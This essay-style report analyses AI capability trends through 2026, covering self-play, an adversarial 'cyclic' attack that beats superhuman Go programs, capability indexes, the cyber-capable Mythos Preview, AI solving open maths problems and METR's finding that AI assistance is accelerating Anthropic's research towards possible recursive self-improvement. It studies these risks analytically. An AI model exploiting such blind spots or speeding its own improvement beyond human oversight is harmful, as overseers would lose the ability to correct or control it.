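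Guidance from a teacher can help a model learn to solve problems it previously could not. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that finds the problems a model cannot solve, gives the model guidance on them, and then applies reinforcement learning. The method improved results in three families of models, both with one attempt and with 256. This is consistent with the earlier finding by Yue and colleagues that models can learn new reasoning from a stronger source.

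Most of this research used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer and fairly short training runs, so it may not describe the largest systems. Within those limits, the findings agree more than the papers' titles suggest. Training on problems with checkable answers can create new ability if the problems are just beyond what the model can do, but standard training sets contain too few such problems. Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing new problems repeatedly as the model improves. Self-play at Go does this automatically, but it is hard to do elsewhere, which is a large part of why language models have not repeated AlphaZero's rapid improvement.

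### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

Self-play can leave serious gaps even in Go, where all four conditions hold. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes a program trained solely to beat KataGo. It learned to lure KataGo into forming a ring-shaped group of stones, then surround and capture the group before KataGo reacted to the danger. This "cyclic" attack could succeed even when KataGo ran ten million simulations before each move, compared with the 800 AlphaZero used in training.

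The attack does not require superhuman skill. One of the researchers, an experienced Go player, learned to carry it out without a computer's help and convincingly beat several superhuman programs.

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retrained attacker won 65 per cent of games against the December 2023 version when KataGo used 4,096 simulations a move. The developer then added positions from that attacker's games to the training. Another retrained attacker, which aimed for larger rings, still won 56 per cent of its games against the May 2024 version, even though KataGo now used 65,536 simulations a move. The defences lowered the attackers' success rate but did not remove the weakness. The researchers note that human players find these positions easy.

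A likely reason is that an opponent of equal strength has the same blind spots. If neither side understands ring-shaped groups, neither will exploit the other's mistake, and the game results won't reveal it. KataGo's Elo rating measures how well it does against opponents that play roughly as it does, and can't show how it would do against a very different one.

KataGo, a Go program trained by self-play, is much stronger than people in ordinary games but weaker than them in some unusual ones. Its millions of training games left out a situation that an amateur can create on purpose, even though Go has a small board and fixed rules. This kind of weakness would matter more outside games. An AI that learned medicine or engineering by self-play would have far more situations to overlook, and a failed treatment or bridge can't be undone and tried again. KataGo's weakness is also a reason to be careful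 about what "superhuman" means in arguments about a sudden jump in AI capability.

### David Silver's programme

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, thinks AI should depend less on human data. He and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, predicted in their 2025 essay *The Era of Experience* that AI systems would eventually learn mainly from their own experience over long periods. Their rewards would come from measurable effects in the world rather than a person's opinion of whether a plan looked good.

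Silver has since started a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue the idea. He became a director in January 2026, after leaving DeepMind. Fortune (2026) reports that the London-based company raised $1.1 billion that April at a valuation of $5 billion. It was the largest first funding round ever for a European company. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, written by Huang and Lin on behalf of Sequoia, one of the investors, describes the aim as a "superlearner" that would find out everything for itself, from basic movement to scientific discoveries, without pre-training or imitation.

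The best evidence for this approach comes from Go, where, within 24 hours of training, DeepMind's self-taught network overtook one that imitated human moves. A small experiment by Nguyen and colleagues also suggests that early training can limit what a network learns later. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, using rewards for correct answers. Networks that had first learned from an unbalanced set of examples came to recognise a narrower range of digits over time, while those that started from random values did not. If human text affects language models similarly, a system that never read any might have fewer limits.

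Starting from nothing is much harder in the real world than in Go, though. When two Go players move at random, one of them still wins, so they can learn from the first game. Random actions in a laboratory almost never lead to a discovery. The models that Zhang and colleagues trained could not use rewards in a setting they had hardly seen before, even though they already knew arithmetic.

Simulation could make practice faster, and Huang and Lin mention "a world built to teach it". They imagine a machine that derives the laws of physics from first principles, but in a simulated world it would discover the laws that the programmers had written. To find new ones it would need real experiments, which are limited by the pace of laboratory work. Silver's approach could still succeed if an AI acquired general skills of learning and planning quickly in simulation and then needed only a few real experiments.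 Ineffable's investors are betting a lot of money on this, but AlphaZero provides little evidence about whether it will work, because a network trained on chess cannot even play Go well.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but see a "growing chasm" between its results on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They point out that most tests of whether AI could automate AI research use tasks with easily checked answers. In their own first test, leading AI agents did open-ended research and wrote papers about it, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers.

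Silver might reply that the gap comes from training on human judgement, and that rewards based on real outcomes would close it. Many open-ended tasks do eventually have measurable outcomes, such as whether a medicine works or a company makes money. But these outcomes are slow to arrive, and luck affects them. A Go program learns within minutes who won, while a drug company may wait ten years to learn whether one idea was good. The boundary between the two kinds of task can also move, as it did when DeepMind translated a million maths problems from ordinary language into Lean.

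A breakthrough that helped only with verifiable tasks could still have wide effects, because programming is verifiable and AI research involves a lot of it. But researchers also have to decide which ideas are worth testing and whether a small improvement is real. Epoch AI's test of whether models could invent a training method involved noisy experiments, and a proof checker would not have helped with those.

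## Whether general-purpose AI has jumped

A Go program can leap ahead of its rivals without affecting much besides Go. A jump in general-purpose models such as Gemini would matter far more, because people already use them for many kinds of work, including AI research. Measures of general ability are newer and rougher than Elo ratings, but researchers can use them in the same way to calculate how far ahead of the earlier trend a new model was.

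### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A test that separated the language models of 2023 is too easy for those of 2026, and a test hard enough for the 2026 models would have given the 2023 models scores near zero. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) links many such tests into one scale. It can compare models that took only an old test with models that took only a new one because a few models took both. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd puts the number of tests at 37.

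Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sets out the mathematics for a similar index that covers only mathematics questions:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly, a model one unit better has a 73 per cent chance, and a model two units better has an 88 per cent chance. A computer then looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. Elo uses a curve of the same shape, with opponents in place of questions.

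The formula does not determine where the scale starts or how big a unit is, so Epoch AI set both by giving a score of 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025. One ECI point is therefore a twentieth of the difference between those two models. It does not correspond to any fixed amount of money earned or work done, so a rise of 14 points a year is neither fast nor slow in itself. But the choice of unit cancels out when a lead in points is converted into years.

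Small leads in score mean little, because the scores are imprecise and change when Epoch AI updates its data. Epoch AI scores Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's model of June 2026, at 162.5, with a 90 per cent interval from 159.3 to 165.8. At the recent pace, scores take more than five months to rise by the width of that interval. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 in Epoch AI's earlier analysis and 153.1 in the September 2026 data.

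### Reasoning models

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has since risen at a steady rate of 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this reasoning.

On the day o1-preview came out, the trend line for reasoning models stood at 137.3 and the line for other models at 132.6. Epoch AI calls this gap a one-off jump in performance, and it equals about nine months of progress at the old rate. If the old trend had continued to June 2026, it would have reached about 144. Fable 5 was almost 19 points above that, or nearly three years ahead at the old rate. Only a quarter of that lead came from the initial jump, and most of the rest came from the steeper slope of the line for reasoning models.

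So reasoning models changed the rate of progress, with a small jump at the start. They are probably the nearest thing to a major discovery since the transformer, and even they did not raise general ability by years' worth of progress at once. Progress after that was very steady. Thirteen reasoning models set a new record between September 2024 and June 2026, and none was more than about six weeks ahead of the trend line. Epoch AI fitted the line to those same models, so their progress looks somewhat steadier than it would have looked to a forecaster.

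OpenAI also did not keep the idea to itself for long. DeepSeek's R1 scored 139.7 in January 2025, four months after o1-preview scored 135.8. OpenAI had released a still better model by then, but a lead of a few months is little use if the gains take years to arrive.

It is harder to say when the change began. Epoch AI's earlier analysis found that progress sped up by 90 per cent in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. It also cites a 40 per cent speed-up in October 2024 on METR's time horizon, which measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. A change of slope is difficult to date because the old and new lines start out close together. If progress rises from 6 points a year to 14, a model scores only about three points higher after five months than it would have at the old rate, and that is roughly the measurement error for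 a single model.

There may not have been a sharp break. For its April 2026 report, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures and checked how well each curve predicted later results. On three of the measures (the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index), separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best overall. But several smooth curves that bend upwards also did well, so steady acceleration could also explain the data.

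Progress did not speed up on the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, where a single straight line fitted the results best. Models tested on it must write working machine-learning code in only five attempts and without outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained their models for such restricted conditions. WeirdML V2 also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change. The three measures that did speed up consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. A faster rise in the ECI may therefore overstate the improvement in other kinds of work.

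### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at breaking into software that the company gave it only to selected organisations. It is the best candidate for a jump in a single general-purpose model. Anthropic has its own version of the ECI, which includes internal tests. Its frontier models up to Claude Opus 4.6 had gained 13.6 points a year on that index, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the line:

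time ahead of trend = 5.8 / 13.6 = 0.43 years, or about five months

Anthropic also estimated how much faster its progress had become, but the estimate depended heavily on where it placed the break in the trend. With a break at Opus 4.5, the rate rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8. With a break at Opus 4.6, released two months before Mythos Preview, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4. The 67.4 figure comes almost entirely from one model, and it would describe a lasting trend only if later models had kept up that pace.

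Todd considered four explanations in the weeks after the announcement. Mythos Preview might be a fluke or a sign that Anthropic was catching up with its rivals. It might simply be a bigger model, since its price was about five times as high. Models might have acquired general skills in planning and correcting their own mistakes, in which case the fast progress should continue. Or AI might have made Anthropic's researchers much more productive. Todd thought the first two most plausible.

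If Anthropic was catching up, that would explain why Mythos Preview looks ordinary beside other companies' models. An outside estimate converted Anthropic's figures to Epoch AI's scale and gave a score of about 161, which Todd had heard was slightly too high. The trend for that week was 159.5, so even a score of 161 would be only five or six weeks ahead of trend. A reader of Todd's essay pointed out that the two indexes are not independent evidence, because the converted score is based on Anthropic's own numbers. Still, the conversion shows that a large advance for one company can be a small one for the field.

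Anthropic's release of Opus 4.7 nine days later gave the explanation from size some support. This cheaper model was only 1.0 point above the line through the earlier Claude models, a lead of less than a month and within the margin of error. If Anthropic had found a method that improved every model by five months, Opus 4.7 should have been further above the line. The test is imperfect, because Anthropic may have settled the design of Opus 4.7 before it could use everything it had learned from Mythos Preview.

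Todd used a simple calculation to reject faster research as the explanation. Anthropic's staff thought that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but Ryan Greenblatt estimated that the true figure was about 1.6 times. Research also needs computing power, which AI assistants do not supply, so Todd estimated that this productivity gain would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. The models that helped to build Mythos Preview were weaker than it, so they would have sped up progress even less.

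The choice of tests also matters. Todd's best guess was that Anthropic's index contains more programming and long practical tasks than Epoch AI's, and Mythos Preview was especially good at those. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen computer security tests into a separate index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend, with a 90 per cent interval from three to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

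Even within computer security, Mythos Preview's lead over earlier models was uneven. It was much better at writing exploits, programs that turn a known flaw into a successful attack, but less clearly better at finding flaws. Companies reported many more serious flaws after getting access to it, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million of free use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much use. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

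Todd had proposed watching whether the next one or two big releases were also above the ECI trend. Both were only slightly above it. GPT-5.5 Pro was about six weeks ahead in April, and Claude Fable 5 was about two weeks ahead in June. Fable 5 may be somewhat better than its scores suggest, because its safeguards sometimes passed a question to an older model. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, this happened on roughly 8 per cent of the tasks when the company Artificial Analysis tested it. By the summer, Mythos Preview looked like it had arrived early on the existing trend.

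### The models of autumn 2026

The next models were further from the trend line that Epoch AI had fitted to models up to June. In November Epoch AI reported a record ECI of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. The previous high was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Soon afterwards Epoch AI found that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Claude Fable 5.2. The table compares these scores with the trend.

| Model | Release | ECI | Trend at release | Time ahead |
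|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 162.5 | 162.0 | 2 weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 169 | About 166 | 2–3 months |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 174 | 167.9 | 5 months |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | About 174 | 168.2 | 5 months |

The five-month lead is about the same as the one Mythos Preview achieved on Anthropic's index, but this comparison includes every leading company. The score of 174 is at the top of the range in which Epoch AI expected 90 per cent of new record-holders to fall, so it is surprising but not extraordinary. Changes to the index between September and November could also account for some of the lead.

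The lead built up over two releases. The record rose by 11.5 points in the five months from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2, or about 27 points a year, nearly twice the earlier rate. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 would count as a new trend under AI Impacts' two-step rule. A second change of slope is therefore more likely than a jump, though five months is a short time to judge by.

No company was far ahead of the others. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) records that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released new top models within ten days of each other. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis's index at its most expensive setting, but that the top models are level at the next setting down.

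The autumn models look more dramatic on single tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments that a model must explore and work out for itself, and 100 per cent on ExploitBench, one of the tests in Epoch AI's security index. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, called the result a real leap for leading models and said that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of the levels. The result is strong evidence of a new level of ability, but scores at or near the maximum make it hard to measure how much Astra improved or to compare it with later models.

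### Open problems in mathematics

General-purpose AI seems to have changed most abruptly in mathematics. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult problems with checkable answers, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. The first three scores below come from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, and the last comes from OpenAI.

| Model | Release | Tier 4 score | Odds of solving a problem |
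|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Below 10% | Below 0.11 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | About 75% | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 88% | 7.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 98% | 49 |

The scores rise quickly from almost zero to about 75%, then slowly towards 100%. The odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) measure ability better than the scores do, for the same reason that Elo measures it better than the percentage of games won. The odds grew about 1.8-fold a month from April to September, and at least 1.9-fold a month before that. Opus 4.5 was not the strongest model of its time, so the best available model probably improved more slowly over the winter than the table suggests. On this evidence, ability in mathematics rose extremely fast but fairly steadily.

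Solving problems that nobody has solved is a different achievement. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in a plane, and many more results followed. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, LessWrong, December 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and checked the status of the top 100. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of them in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the most resolved in any one year was four.

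By AI Impacts' formula, this is a huge departure from trend. At the old rate of fewer than 32 problems in 34 years, the last six months brought more than 34 years of progress. That is further ahead of trend than Go programs ever were, and people had certainly been trying to solve these problems. The AI results were also not mostly counterexamples, which can be quick to check and need no deep theory. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

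But the count of solved problems could jump even if ability did not. Mathematicians remove a problem from the list when they solve it, so nearly all the remaining problems are a little too hard for the best human mathematicians. However fast an AI is improving, it solves none of them until it passes that level, and then it can solve many in quick succession.

Suppose the best mathematicians have an ability of 100 on some scale, and 100 famous problems have difficulties spread evenly between 100 and 115. An AI with an ability of 80 gains 10 points a year. For two years it solves none of the problems. In the next six months it gains 5 points, the same as in every earlier half-year, and solves 33 of them.

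The ECI supports this reading. The record score rose by 11.5 points between June and November 2026, or about ten months of progress at the rate of the previous two years. That general improvement accompanied more than three decades' worth of solved problems. Unless the ECI badly understates the improvement in mathematics, most of the difference must come from where the problems lay in difficulty, much as the Atlantic speed record leapt once aircraft could make the crossing.

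More effort probably also contributed. Once models began to solve famous problems, researchers and companies had good reason to try them on many others, and a computer can make far more attempts than a person. As with software flaws, earlier models might have produced some of the 32 results if anyone had run them on those problems for long enough. Running the models of early 2026 on the same problems with the same budget would help separate the effect of effort from that of ability.

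The change still surprised anyone who forecast progress in mathematics by counting solved problems. Someone following FrontierMath would have had several months' warning that models were getting much better, but would not have known which problems they would solve or when.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

If AI has begun to speed up AI research, the steeper trend of autumn 2026 may be the start of recursive self-improvement. The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent 11 weeks, from August to October, studying Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and staff numbers, and employee surveys. They also interviewed about 15 people.

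METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's version of the ECI have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. In one year, this put the company roughly 11 months ahead of its old trend. Based on all its evidence, METR thinks Anthropic is now improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but says it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

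Other ways of analysing the tests give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), and METR's figure drops to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. So part of the speed-up may again be Anthropic catching up. Epoch AI's public scores allow a rough check. The record rose by about 13 points a year from September 2024 to October 2025, then by about 22 points a year until Fable 5.2, which is 1.7 times as fast. That comparison depends on only three models, but it suggests that the whole field has sped up somewhat.

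Results from unreleased models help distinguish a single jump from a faster rate of progress. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR saw results for three such models, which finished training between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz observes that the public models' results alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no change in pace afterwards. The unreleased models' results rule that out because they kept improving at the faster rate.

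METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the present acceleration to AI assistance, although it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and the contributions are additive, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI assistance.

Employees gave much higher figures in informal polls. Users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they gave for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. People gave them quickly, and a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast still has to wait for experiments to finish. The models mostly work as assistants, which fits Epoch AI's finding that models could not yet invent a strong new training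 method on their own. METR did see signs that they will soon do more by themselves.

METR's estimate may be too high. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists two reasons that METR itself gives: the index favours tasks with easily checked answers, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. But the acceleration could grow as AI takes over more of the research. METR found no shortage of ideas, data or computing power that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but its view of these limits changed several times during the visit, and it has little confidence in this conclusion.

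The order of events is more informative for the takeoff debate than the exact rate. Anthropic seems to have spent at least several months in the stage that Christiano expected, in which AI is only moderately useful for research. Yudkowsky could reply that a doubling of speed shows only that the feedback has started, not how abruptly it might strengthen once AI no longer needs human researchers.

The warning signs were also easy to miss from outside. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR thought Anthropic's public report from August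 understated the acceleration.

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would give competitors "a road map". Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the remaining gains came from many small improvements or from one or two important ideas. A laboratory that found a missing insight would have the same reason to keep it secret, and the first public sign might be a few model releases slightly above the trend.
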